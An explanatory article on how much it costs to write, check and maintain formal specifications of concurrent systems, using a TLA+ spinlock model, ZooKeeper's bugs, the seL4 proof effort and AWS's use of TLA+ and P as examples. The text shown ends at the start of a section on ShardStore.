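# The cost of writing and maintaining formal specifications of complex systems, and whether AI can reduce it

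## What a formal specification is and where the work goes

A formal specification describes, in a mathematical language, how a system behaves and which properties it must have. Because the language has exact rules, a computer can check whether the behaviour has those properties and report where it doesn't. Engineers mostly write such specifications for software in which many things happen at once, such as operating-system kernels and databases that run on several machines. A bug there may appear only after one particular order of messages and crashes, which ordinary tests seldom produce. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists Amazon, Microsoft's Azure, MongoDB and LinkedIn among those that check production systems with TLA+, a widely used specification language for concurrent and distributed systems.

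The drawback of formal specifications is the labour of writing and maintaining them. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) recall in *Specula* that writing good TLA+ specifications of two open-source systems took months and required people who knew both the code and TLA+. Specifications also go out of date, because programmers change the code without updating them. Since 2025, researchers and companies have been giving parts of this work to coding agents, which are language models that read files, run tools and revise their work over many steps. How much labour this saves depends on the part of the work, and the parts are easiest to tell apart in a very small example.

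### A lock and its model

A spinlock protects data shared by several threads (strands of a program that run at the same time). A thread must take the lock before it touches the data. If another thread holds the lock, the waiting thread keeps retrying, or "spins", until it succeeds. *SYSMOBENCH* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether AI can model real systems, includes the spinlock from Asterinas, an operating-system kernel written in Rust. The paper prints a simplified version of the lock's code beside a TLA+ model that an AI agent wrote.

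The code keeps a single Boolean that is true while a thread holds the lock. To take the lock, a thread runs a compare-and-exchange instruction, which sets the Boolean to true if it is false and prevents any other thread from changing it between the check and the write. If the Boolean is already true, the instruction fails and the thread tries again. To release the lock, the thread sets the Boolean to false.

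TLA+ describes a system as states and steps. A state gives every variable a value, and a step leads from one state to the next. The spinlock model has two variables. `lock_state` stands for the Boolean, and `pc` records how far each thread has got: idle, trying, spinning or locked. In the initial state `lock_state` is FALSE and every thread is idle. Three actions define the possible steps.

| Action | When a thread can take it | What changes |
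|---|---|---|
| StartLock | The thread is idle | The thread becomes trying |
| Acquire | The thread is trying or spinning | If `lock_state` is FALSE, it becomes TRUE and the thread becomes locked; otherwise the thread becomes spinning |
| Unlock | The thread is locked | `lock_state` becomes FALSE and the thread becomes idle |

At each step, any one thread can take any one of the actions available to it. The model has no fixed schedule, so it covers every order in which the threads could run.

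The author must still write down what "correct" means. The main property is mutual exclusion, which means that at most one thread is in the locked state at any time. In TLA+ this is written `Cardinality({t \in Threads : pc[t] = "locked"}) <= 1`. It is an invariant, a property that must hold in every state the system can reach. Invariants are the most common kind of safety property, a claim that something bad never happens. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, for example that every thread that takes the lock later releases it. The three actions alone do not guarantee this, because TLA+ allows a system to stand still forever unless the author adds a fairness assumption. Here, the assumption is that a thread able to unlock eventually does. Even then, one thread may spin forever while the others take turns with the lock.

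The model also omits the "guard" object that wraps the lock in the real code and releases it automatically, the routines for printing debug messages, and the data that the lock protects. A model's abstraction level is how much of the code's detail it keeps.

### Counting the states

With two threads, the reachable states fit in a small grid. At first, both threads are idle and the lock is free. On one path, thread 1 starts and acquires the lock, then thread 2 starts, fails to acquire it and spins. When thread 1 unlocks, it becomes idle, thread 2 is still spinning and the lock is free. Following every such path until no new state turns up gives the grid below, where each cell shows the lock as free or held.

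| | Thread 2 idle | Thread 2 trying | Thread 2 spinning | Thread 2 locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thread 1 idle** | free | free | free | held |
| **Thread 1 trying** | free | free | free | held |
| **Thread 1 spinning** | free | free | never | held |
| **Thread 1 locked** | held | held | held | never |

The variables could combine in 32 ways, but only 14 of those combinations occur. The bottom right cell, where both threads hold the lock, would break mutual exclusion, but no path leads there. The two threads also cannot spin at the same time. A thread spins only after it fails to take the lock because the other thread holds it. When the holder releases the lock, it becomes idle, and if it tries again while the lock is free, it succeeds.

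The same reasoning works for n threads. While the lock is free, each thread is idle, trying or spinning, and every combination is possible except all threads spinning, which gives 3ⁿ − 1 states. While one of the n threads holds the lock, each of the others can be in any of those three conditions, which gives n·3ⁿ⁻¹ more.

| Threads | Reachable states |
|---|---|
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 53 |
| 4 | 188 |
| 5 | 647 |
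| 10 | 255,878 |
| 20 | about 26.7 billion |

So each extra thread more than triples the count, for a lock whose code fits on one page. This growth is called state-space explosion, and extra variables or finer detail also cause it. According to the notes to *kernel tla*, a collection of TLA+ models of Linux kernel code, a full check of one memory-management model may take over two days, compared with less than an hour with only four tasks. ZooKeeper is a service that other distributed programs use to store shared settings and to coordinate. Ouyang and colleagues report that a check of its official system specification, with three servers, three transactions and up to three crashes and three network failures, does not finish in ten days.

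### Contracts, designs and implementations

Engineers call three different things a specification. One is a contract, which states what must hold when a program calls a particular function (the precondition) and what will hold when that function returns (the postcondition). The documentation page for Asterinas' *SpinLock* includes a contract for its `lock` function. It has no precondition, and its postcondition is that the caller receives a guard with the only permission to access the protected data. That permission exists only for the proof and is absent from the running program. The contract does not mention spinning or guarantee that the call will return.

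A model of a protocol or design describes how the parts of a system work together, independently of the code that implements it. Vanlightly, an engineer who specifies distributed systems for a living, considers this the normal use of TLA+. In *A primer on formal verification and TLA+*, Vanlightly advises modelling what a system should do and leaving out optimisations and implementation details.

A system model describes how an actual implementation behaves. It looks like a design model and uses the same language, but its author has to make it match the code. The spinlock model is a small example.

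ZooKeeper's implementation splits up a step that its design treats as indivisible. Its servers follow a protocol named Zab, in which one server leads and the others copy its history of transactions. When a new leader takes over, each follower must record the number of the new term (the "epoch") and accept the leader's history. The published protocol requires a follower to do both atomically, so the protocol specification that Ouyang and colleagues wrote has one action for it. Their system specification, which they wrote from the source code, still had one action. But the Java code updates the epoch, then queues the transactions for another thread to write to disk, then sends an acknowledgement. A follower that crashes after updating the epoch but before the transactions are written can restart with the new epoch and the old history. Checking either specification can't find this failure, because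 both combine the two updates into one action.

Ouyang and colleagues split the action into its real parts and modelled the separate logging thread. They found six serious bugs in ZooKeeper, whose consequences included lost and inconsistent data. They could not have found five of the six with the earlier system specification. Many of the bugs came from performance optimisations that programmers had been making since 2017. The group found the same gap in published TLA+ specifications of MongoDB, etcd, TiDB and others, which often leave out concurrency inside a single machine.

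This case shows why implementations are harder to model than protocols. They contain more detail, because programmers split one step of the protocol into several for speed and add error paths that the protocol's designers never considered. There is also more code to read. In the SysMoBench collection, the spinlock's source has 213 lines, while an implementation of Raft, a protocol by which servers agree on a shared log, has 2,159. And the code keeps changing, whereas a published protocol mostly stays the same. Raft has had a TLA+ specification all along, yet its implementations still have bugs. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, published by Antithesis, a company that sells testing, attributes them to the gap between a specification and production code.

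### What the checks can establish

Model checking is an automatic search through a model's reachable states for one that breaks a property. TLC, the usual tool for TLA+, automates the search that the grid above did by hand. When it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there. Suppose the spinlock's code looked at the Boolean in one step and set it in another. An accurate model would then have two actions in place of Acquire, and TLC would soon produce a counterexample in which both threads find the lock free and then both take it. A search that finishes without a violation establishes the property for every reachable state of that model at that size. The result does not cover a third thread if the engineer configured two, and it does not apply to code that the model misdescribes.

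A machine-checked proof can cover any number of threads. A person or an AI writes the argument, and a program such as Isabelle, Rocq, Lean or the TLA+ Proof System verifies every step. The usual method is to show that an invariant holds at the start and that no action can break it. Mutual exclusion alone can't be proved this way. It holds in a state where one thread is locked but `lock_state` is FALSE, yet another thread could then acquire the lock and break it. The system never reaches that state, but the proof has to show this too. It therefore needs a stronger invariant, that exactly one thread is locked when `lock_state` is TRUE and none when it is FALSE. StartLock changes neither `lock_state` nor the number of locked threads. Acquire either turns "none and FALSE" into "one and TRUE" or leaves both unchanged, and Unlock turns "one and TRUE" back into "none and FALSE". The invariant therefore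 holds for any number of threads. Finding it took a minute here, but in a large system, finding hundreds of such invariants is much of the work of proof.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code of the seL4 operating-system kernel follows its specification, assuming that the compiler, assembly code and hardware work correctly. A proved system can still fail if such assumptions are wrong. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems that had machine-checked proofs. The bugs were in the specifications, the supporting tools and the unverified code around the proved part. In more than eight months of looking, they found none in the proved protocols.

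Refinement is a proof that a more abstract description of a system allows everything a more detailed description does. For example, the spinlock model refines an abstract lock with one variable, the holder, which is either nobody or one thread. A successful Acquire changes the holder from nobody to a thread, Unlock changes it back, and trying and spinning leave it unchanged. Safety properties proved of the abstract lock therefore also hold for the spinlock model. In principle one could build a chain of such proofs from a protocol down to running code, but Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, call this "a daunting task", partly because ordinary programming languages give no explicit control over which operations happen as one indivisible step. Sometimes no such proof exists, as with ZooKeeper, whose system specification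 does not strictly refine its protocol specification because the programmers had departed from the protocol.

Trace validation is a way to check code against a model that takes less work. Engineers add logging to the code, run it, and have TLC search for a path through the model that matches the log. If there is none, the code and the model disagree. Cirstea and colleagues tried this on several distributed programs and found disagreements in every one. One program was supposed to commit a transaction once all participants were ready, but it counted "ready" messages without recording who had sent them. A participant that resent its message after a timeout could therefore trigger a premature commit.

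When a log disagrees with the model, the code may have a bug, the model may be too strict, or the log may be misleading. Suppose thread 1 releases the spinlock and writes its log entry a moment later. If thread 2 takes the lock and logs that first, the log shows two holders even though the lock worked correctly. Agreement is even weaker evidence, because it covers only the recorded runs, and a sparse log may match a path that the program never took. A model that permitted everything would match every log. Trace validation therefore tests conformance, meaning agreement between a model and the behaviour of the code, but does not prove it.

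### Six tasks

The work of formal specification divides into six tasks: understanding the system, choosing the abstraction level, stating the properties, checking or proving them, showing that the system conforms to the specification, and updating everything after a change. These tasks require different skills, and a tool that makes one much easier may not help with the next.

Engineers have to understand a system before they can describe it mathematically. When Vanlightly set out to specify how Apache Kafka, a widely used messaging system, copies data between servers, no single description of the protocol existed. The protocol had grown for more than a decade, and Vanlightly had to work from the code and a few scattered design documents. The resulting specification was the largest and most complex Vanlightly had written, and the work also produced the missing prose description.

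Choosing the abstraction level means guessing where the bugs are. A model that is too coarse misses them, and one that is too fine takes too long to search. Ouyang and colleagues therefore varied the detail within one model. They kept the fine detail for the part of ZooKeeper that copies transactions and combined the eight actions of leader election and its aftermath into one, while preserving everything the other parts could observe. TLC then found a first violation in 11 seconds, compared with eight and a half hours when election was left at its original level of detail. The group's table lists 18 hours of human work for the coarsening, 8 for splitting the step wrongly modelled as atomic and 40 for modelling the threads, though its text gives 40 hours for all the work. One person who knew both ZooKeeper and TLA+ did the work, starting from an existing specification.

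Stating the properties was easy for the spinlock, but *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* (Wayne, 2019) ranks finding the right specification among the biggest challenges in the field, since a proof shows only that code matches what somebody wrote down. Published protocols come with a list of properties, but for code someone usually has to work them out. For ZooKeeper, ten invariants came from the protocol and eleven from exceptions and assertions in the Java code. Three of the six bugs first showed up as violations of those code-level invariants, so a checker given only the protocol's invariants could have missed them.

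Checking was the first task that computers took over. In model checking, the human work is mostly choosing limits that the machine can handle and reading the counterexamples. Proving still takes far more work, so Vanlightly sticks to model checking, since there is also a product to build.

Showing that code conforms to a specification can take longer than writing the specification. In *CONVEROS*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) specified twelve concurrency modules of Asterinas, about 4,000 lines of Rust, and recorded how long the work took. They spent a day and a half writing a 49-line specification for the spinlock and five days showing that it matched the code. Across all twelve modules, however, specification took longer, at 43.5 person-days compared with 21.5 for conformance. The spinlock was the simplest module, and its conformance time probably included setting up the logging for the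 rest. The whole effort took about four person-months and found 20 bugs. Model checking found only nine of them, and the group found the other 11 while writing models or running test cases.

Updating repeats the other five on a smaller scale, for as long as the software lives. Ouyang and colleagues used their ZooKeeper model to examine four proposed bug fixes. For each fix, they had to add between 68 and 102 lines to the model and remove between 29 and 66. The work was worthwhile, because TLC found a violation in all four within five minutes. But it covered only four patches to one part of one system, and the people doing it had written the model themselves. Automation helps detect when the code and the model no longer match. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, a platform for trustworthy shared services, now runs trace validation in its routine automated tests for this purpose.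 Somebody must still work out whether the code or the model is wrong and repair it. Ouyang and colleagues write that they have "no silver bullet" beyond rerunning the conformance checks and revising the specification after each change.

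## The seL4 kernel: the cost of a full proof and of changing the code afterwards

seL4 is a microkernel, a deliberately small operating-system kernel that leaves device drivers, file systems and most other services to ordinary programs. Only the kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. Researchers in Australia finished proving its C code correct in July 2009 and published detailed accounts of the effort. They also went on changing the kernel, and each change could mean repairing the proof, so seL4 offers evidence about upkeep as well as first cost.

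The kernel has flown in Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) reports that security testers with full control of a Linux virtual machine on board could not break out of it or disturb the rest of the system.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe the kernel at three levels of detail and link the levels by refinement proofs.

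| Level | What it settles | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each call to the kernel does, including argument formats and errors | 4,900 lines of Isabelle |
| Executable specification | Which data structures and algorithms the kernel uses | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, generated from 5,700 lines of Haskell |
| C implementation | How the data sit in memory, and low-level optimisations | 8,700 lines of C |

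The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows how the specifications and the code differ. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing. The executable specification narrows this to one policy, in which the scheduler keeps a queue of threads for each priority and searches from the highest priority down. The C code implements the same policy with arrays and pointers.

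The middle level began as a prototype that operating-system developers could read and run on a simulator, written in the programming language Haskell. A tool translated the prototype into Isabelle. The developers then rewrote the kernel in C by hand, because Haskell programs need a supporting runtime that is much bigger than the kernel and pauses to reclaim memory.

To prove that one level refines another, the team first defined which of their states correspond. For instance, the record of who passed which access right to whom is a tree at the abstract level and a linked list one level down. The team then showed that, from any pair of corresponding states, every step of the detailed version has a matching step in the abstract version, and that the resulting states also correspond. Repeating this argument covers a run of any length. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines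 the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

The proof covers every possible behaviour of the programs running on the kernel, including malicious behaviour. As long as its assumptions hold, no program can make the kernel crash, follow a null pointer or loop forever. The 2009 proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It left out the 1,200 lines that start the machine, as well as the assembly code. The group later produced a largely automatic proof that the compiled binary matches the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The proofs still don't cover secrets that leak through timing.

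### Counting the person-years

Published figures for the effort spent on seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years, mostly because they cover different things. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives a breakdown that can be used to recalculate most of these figures.

| Person-years | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Designing and programming the kernel, including the Haskell prototype |
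| 11 | The two refinement proofs: 8 for the first and 3 for the second |
| 20 | Those proofs, plus 9 person-years on proof libraries, tools and methods that other projects can reuse |
| 20.5 | The same, plus seven months on the abstract and executable specifications |
| 22.7 | Everything above, including the kernel |

On its website, the Trustworthy Systems group rounds the total for design, documentation, code and proof to about 25 person-years. All these numbers are rough, because the group began counting hours carefully only for later proofs.

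*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) gives figures of 12 person-years and $350 per line of code. It cites the 2009 paper for both, but that paper's account of the effort contains neither. The 12 is probably the 11 person-years of proof plus the half-year spent on specifications. The $350 is close to the $362 in the 2014 paper, which spreads all 22.7 person-years over the code. The two figures don't match, because the 2014 figure implies a rate of about $139,000 per person-year, and 12 person-years at that rate would come to about $190 per line.

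The usual figure of 200,000 lines of Isabelle includes libraries, frameworks and automatically generated proofs. The two refinement proofs themselves have about 165,000 lines, 110,000 in the first and 55,000 in the second.

Writing the abstract specification took about four person-months, less than 2% of the 22.7 person-years. That understates the effort, because much of the work of getting the specification right was counted as part of the proof. The first refinement proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of the changes concerned bugs in the design or its algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier.

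The team spent about 6.4 person-years proving more than 150 invariants. That is 80% of the 8 person-years spent on the first refinement, and more than half of all the work on the two proofs. The hardest invariants justify shortcuts in the kernel's algorithms. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, for example, it must check that nothing still refers to the old contents. It does one quick test on the record of access rights instead of searching all of memory, and that test is enough only because of several invariants about every object and access right in the system.

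The second proof was easier because the design was settled, and it needed no invariants on the C code. It uncovered 144 defects, after student projects and moving the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places in the code that a programmer forgot to update. None were errors in the algorithms, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

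The group expected a second kernel of this kind to need 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof, or $127 per line, because the tools and methods now exist. They did not build a second kernel to test this forecast. A standard estimating tool gave 4 person-years for an ordinary kernel of this size without any proof. The 2014 paper cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for one of the higher levels of security certification, which demands less than the seL4 proof. The 2009 paper printed this figure as $10,000, which the later paper calls a typo.

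### How effort grows with the statement

seL4's version history also lets researchers look for a rule that would predict the cost of a proof. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) took the size and effort of nine projects connected with the seL4 proof and found that person-weeks grow linearly with lines of proof, both for projects and for individual people. In their 2017 review, Klein and colleagues show the fit for six proofs and three specifications. A straight line accounts for 91% of the variation in effort. In a second set of data, which compares the size of 24 individual contributions with the effort reported for them, it accounts for 93%. The two lines have quite different slopes, so a rate measured in one setting may mislead in another. Even the two original proofs differ: the first grew by about 13,750 lines per person-year and the second by more than 18,000.

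The number of lines in a proof is a poor basis for estimating its cost in advance, because it isn't known until the proof is finished. The size of the statement to be proved is known earlier. In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of its statement. The study covers 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) and about 215,000 lines of proof. Four of its six projects belong to seL4, and the other two are large software proofs from a public archive of Isabelle work. For each lemma, the researchers counted the distinct definitions its statement involves and the total lines needed to prove it. They fitted a quadratic curve to each project, and the curves account for 69% to 94% of the variation in proof size.

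The original seL4 proofs grew by an average of about 15,000 lines per person-year, or 1,250 per person-month. At that rate, a hypothetical statement with 100 definitions and a 1,250-line proof would take about one person-month to prove.

| Definitions in the statement | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,250 | 1 person-month |
| 110 | about 1,510 | 1.2 person-months |
| 200 | 5,000 | 4 person-months |
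| 300 | 11,250 | 9 person-months |

Doubling the size of a statement quadruples the work, and making it 10% larger adds 21% to the work. The starting values here are invented, and a real project would have to measure its own, because the curves for the six projects differ widely. For small statements, the work may also grow more slowly than the square of the size, since part of it is fixed or grows only in proportion to the size.

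In microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Gernot Heiser, one of the designers of seL4, gives an intuitive reason for the square. To prove an invariant, one must consider all the state it depends on and all the code that could change that state. A kernel with 10 operations and 10 invariants therefore has 100 combinations to check, and one with 20 of each has 400.

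When Matichuk and colleagues measured statements, they left out any definition that never appears in the proof. They did this because people often state a lemma in more detail than its proof uses, and with the raw counts the relationship was much weaker in most cases. Leaving out unused definitions is easy once the proof exists, but a planner would have to guess which ones to omit. The researchers argue that someone who knows the system could do this reasonably well. A later study of the whole archive, which Klein and colleagues describe, found a good quadratic fit in only about 50 of some 200 entries, though software proofs were prominent among the best fits.

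To extend the results from single lemmas to whole systems, the group compared the specification and C code for each function that seL4 offers to programs, and found that their sizes grow roughly in proportion. If that holds elsewhere, twice as much code means about four times as much proof effort. Klein and colleagues treat this as something to investigate further, because their studies measured different parts of the project and the two linear relationships have little support outside seL4.

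The quadratic rule casts doubt on a common measure of progress, the number of lines of proof per line of code. Papers on newer verified systems often report a lower ratio than seL4's, as evidence that verification has become more efficient. microkerneldude objects that the ratio ignores how much each system's specification requires. The same sorting function is easier to verify if the specification requires only a sorted list of the right length than if the list must also contain the original numbers, each the right number of times. seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as that of SeKVM, a verified hypervisor (a program that runs virtual machines). Squaring that gives 8.3, and seL4's proof is 6.9 times as long as SeKVM's. But CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has a shorter specification than SeKVM and four times as much proof. A comparison of so few systems can discredit the old ratio,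 but it can't establish the quadratic rule.

### Why a small change can be expensive

Klein and colleagues wrote in 2009 that they could not give a general figure for the effort a change requires, but their paper and the 2014 paper both report individual cases.

| Change | Extent | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day of programming | 2–3 days |
| New call that runs a fixed sequence of existing calls | A day of design and programming | Less than a week |
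| Fast path, a hand-optimised route for common messages | Substantial, but with no change in what the kernel does | About 5 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code modified and another 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last row, on reply capabilities, stands out. A capability is a token, protected by the kernel, that gives its holder a particular right, such as sending messages to a certain program. A program that receives a request from another program needs a way to answer it. The team made answering more efficient by adding reply capabilities, which the kernel creates when the request arrives and deletes as soon as the receiver uses them.

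Until then, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only in a few carefully controlled operations. Creating or deleting one is safe only if many conditions hold, and the existing proofs relied on those controls. Now the kernel could do either in the middle of passing a message. The team had to prove the conditions again for many new paths through the code, and some conditions turned out to be false on those paths. The team handled these cases by writing special-case proofs or changing the invariants. Each changed invariant then needed a new proof for the whole kernel, including operations that nobody had modified.

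The feature also added a rule that a thread must be waiting for a reply whenever a reply capability for it exists. Any operation that could wake the thread for another reason has to preserve this rule, even if its programmer never thought about replies. In all, re-verification took 17% of the effort spent on the original proof up to then. Donaldson (2026) uses the case to illustrate a difficulty that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted in 1979.

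A local optimisation, by contrast, requires little proof work because it changes how the C code does something but not what the kernel does, so the abstract specification and most of the invariants still hold. The fast path, too, mainly affected the second refinement proof. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor guide to the proof effort. Klein and colleagues suggest counting how many lemmas mention the functions and definitions that a change touches, though in 2017 they had not yet tested this as a predictor.

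Sometimes the specification has to change even though the code hardly does. The group wanted to prove that seL4 keeps data confidential by reasoning about the abstract specification, which is much simpler than the code. But where that specification permits several outcomes, the code's choice among them could depend on secret data, and refinement would not rule this out. The group therefore removed the choices that a program could observe from the specification and repaired the existing proofs to match. This took 18.5 person-months, almost as much as the 20.4 spent on the confidentiality proofs themselves. A proof that programs cannot alter data without permission took only 7.4 person-months, and its result carried over to the code directly. The group estimates that this proof would have taken about ten times as much effort without the earlier work.

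Verification also removes some maintenance, because once the proof is complete, programmers no longer have to fix bugs in the verified C code. But they do have to decide which improvements are worth proving, and in 2014 this left the verified kernel slower than the best unverified version. It needed 227 processor cycles to deliver a short message, compared with 188. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but expected less benefit from each further round of proof.

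### Keeping the proofs up to date

The maintainers treat the proofs much as other programmers treat tests. By 2014, an automated system rechecked all of them after every commit (a recorded change to the code) and reported which parts no longer held, and someone then repaired those parts. Developers tried new features on an experimental branch and merged them into the main version only after talking to the verification team, because the proof would then need updating.

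Gerwin Klein (2015) called this "significant work" on the project's mailing list, but thought that the team could keep it up. The team tried to choose changes that suited the existing design, and some experimental features had been waiting for a while because they weren't ready for verification. The reported maintenance effort is therefore hard to generalise, because it comes from people who knew the proof well and could avoid or postpone the changes that needed the most work. A company that has to ship a feature by a certain date may not be able to do that.

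The proofs and specifications that need maintaining have also grown. They had reached 480,000 lines by 2014, and the proofs alone exceeded 600,000 lines by 2017, largely because the group had added security properties and support for more hardware. According to the seL4 project's website, the main results now apply to the compiled kernel on ARM and RISC-V processors. Verification of a variant for real-time systems was still in progress in 2025.

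Public money paid for much of this work. The original research took place at NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government, and at the University of New South Wales. By 2017 several of the researchers worked at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO. In 2020 the project set up the seL4 Foundation, which collects fees from its members. The published accounts give costs for the original proof and for individual changes, but no yearly cost for keeping everything up to date.

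### Designing later systems to be cheaper to prove

If effort grows with the square of the specification's size, dividing a system into parts should greatly reduce the total effort. For example, a system that would take 100 person-years to verify as a whole could be split into ten equal modules. Each module would have a tenth of the specification and take a hundredth of the effort, or one person-year, so all ten would take ten person-years.

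microkerneldude calls this arithmetic vastly over-simplified. The modules will differ in size, their specifications will probably add up to more than the original one, and somebody has to prove that they work together. If the specifications grow by 20% in total, the ten modules need 14.4 person-years, before any work on the combination. That would still be a large saving, but only for a system that comes apart cleanly. seL4 does not, because almost everything in the kernel is connected to everything else, which is also why so many of its invariants concern the whole system. Heiser therefore doubted in April 2025 that anyone would soon verify a comparable kernel for much less.

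Designers have more choice in the software that runs on top of the kernel. Heiser and colleagues describe LionsOS, an operating system for devices such as aircraft, cars and medical equipment. It uses seL4 to isolate its modules, each of which has one job and a narrow interface. The network driver, for example, only translates between a particular network card and a standard interface. It handles pointers to the data, but the kernel gives it no access to the data. Separate modules for outgoing and incoming traffic share the card between programs. Because the kernel enforces the boundaries, an engineer should be able to verify each module without considering what the others might do to its memory.

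LionsOS also avoids general-purpose policies. Linux has one scheduler for every kind of use, and the scheduler's code grew from about 11,000 lines in 2011 to more than 30,000 in a recent version. A LionsOS designer who needs a different rule for sharing the network replaces one small module with another. If the new module keeps the same interface, the proofs of the other modules should still hold, which was not the case with reply capabilities.

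LionsOS outperformed Linux and the other systems in its developers' comparison, on workloads that involve a lot of switching between modules. The time this switching takes is the usual objection to having so many modules. The savings on proof are less certain, because the developers designed the system for verification but have not yet verified it.

Another approach is to generate part of the proof along with the code. Klein and colleagues describe Cogent, a programming language whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the C code matches the source program, so people have to reason only about the simpler source. The group wrote two file systems in Cogent, proved two key operations of one of them correct, and estimated that the language cuts verification effort by a third to a half. However, Cogent has no recursion or built-in loops, so programmers must call separately written C code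 for these. The automatic proof doesn't cover that C code, so someone must verify it by hand or trust it.

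## Amazon Web Services: specifying designs, testing against reference models and rerunning proofs

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage, databases and computing power, and its engineers keep changing the software behind these services while customers use it. The seL4 team sometimes held back a feature until a proof was ready, but AWS's engineers could not. Since 2011, AWS has used specifications in ways that take less work than the seL4 proof but also establish less. Its engineers have modelled designs without connecting the models to the code, tested a storage program against a much simpler version of itself, and proved parts of an encryption library with tools that redo most of the work after each change.

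### Specifying the design and leaving out the code

*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how the company came to use TLA+. Newcombe was dissatisfied with several successful distributed systems at Amazon because they still had bugs, and some kinds of bug can destroy customers' data before anyone notices them. Like many engineers, Newcombe thought that formal methods suited only tiny problems, but a paper by Pamela Zave, who had used the modelling language Alloy to find serious bugs in a well-known protocol from MIT, suggested otherwise. Newcombe tried Alloy, found no practical way to describe AWS's data structures in it, and switched to TLA+.

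By 2014, AWS engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems. The paper lists six of the specifications, four of them written in PlusCal, which looks more like an ordinary programming language than TLA+ does. A tool translates PlusCal into TLA+.

| System | Part specified | Lines, without comments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm that tolerates faults | 804 | Two bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
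| S3 | Redistribution of data in the background | 645 | One bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 | Three bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 | Three bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Data structure shared without locks | 223 | More confidence, but a liveness bug missed because nobody checked liveness |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | One bug, and confirmation that an aggressive optimisation was safe |

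Engineers from entry level upwards learned TLA+ and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them in their evenings and weekends and without training. Tim Rath, who designed DynamoDB's replication, learned the language and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. He had already tested the code with simulated message loss, duplication and reordering, run long stress tests, and written informal proofs of the design. He thought the specification had taken less time than the informal proofs. The model checker TLC, running on a cluster of ten machines, found a bug that could lose data and that design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed. The bug required a particular sequence of failures and recoveries, interleaved with other processing, and the shortest trace that showed it had 35 steps. AWS had seen equally complicated combinations of events in its real systems.

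These specifications are short because they leave out the code. A few hundred lines can describe the essentials of a replication algorithm, but not the details of the program that implements it. Leaving out the code also means engineers don't have to show that it conforms to the specification, which took years for seL4. The specifications take less work to maintain too, because an engineer has to revise the model only when the design changes, and most commits don't change it.

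When a design changes, the existing specification makes the new design easier to check. After DynamoDB's launch, Rath designed a feature for moving data between data centres and added it to the existing specification. TLC found a subtle bug in the feature's initial design, and Rath fixed it. Another engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, specified an S3 algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found the bug within seconds. When Munteanu added the team's already reviewed fix to the model, TLC showed that the same problem could still occur in another way. A stronger fix then passed the check.

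When engineers first hear about TLA+, they usually ask how they can know that the code implements the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues answer, "we don't", but they expect some indirect benefit, because an engineer who understands the design should make fewer mistakes when implementing it. Engineers can also turn parts of the model's invariants into assertions, which are checks that run inside the program.

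The models fail to predict some performance problems. If a server slows down for a moment, its clients may time out and resend their requests. The extra requests slow the server further, and the service may become unusable even though every component is following the design. TLA+ can express a limit on response time, but AWS's disks and networks don't guarantee one, so a model that assumed such a limit would be unrealistic.

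The figure of two to three weeks to learn TLA+ comes from early users, several of whom took it up on their own initiative and then wrote the paper. Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, report that many engineers struggled with the language once its use spread beyond the first teams, and attribute this to its resemblance to mathematics. Since 2019, AWS has therefore been developing P, a language in which engineers describe a design as a set of state machines that send each other messages, which is close to how they already think about their services. The S3 team used P when it redesigned the service so that a read always returns the latest write, and removed several design bugs early.

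In 2023 AWS also built PObserve, a trace-validation tool that partly restores the connection between specification and code by checking logs from tests and production against a P specification. Engineers at MongoDB have tried the same approach with TLA+.

### Testing a program against a simpler one

For ShardStore, the program that keeps S3's data on hard disks, AWS wanted to check the code itself. In 2021 ShardStore had more than 40,000 lines of Rust and held hundreds of petabytes, and its engineers were continuously deploying changes around the world. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method intended to keep working after the formal-methods experts had left.

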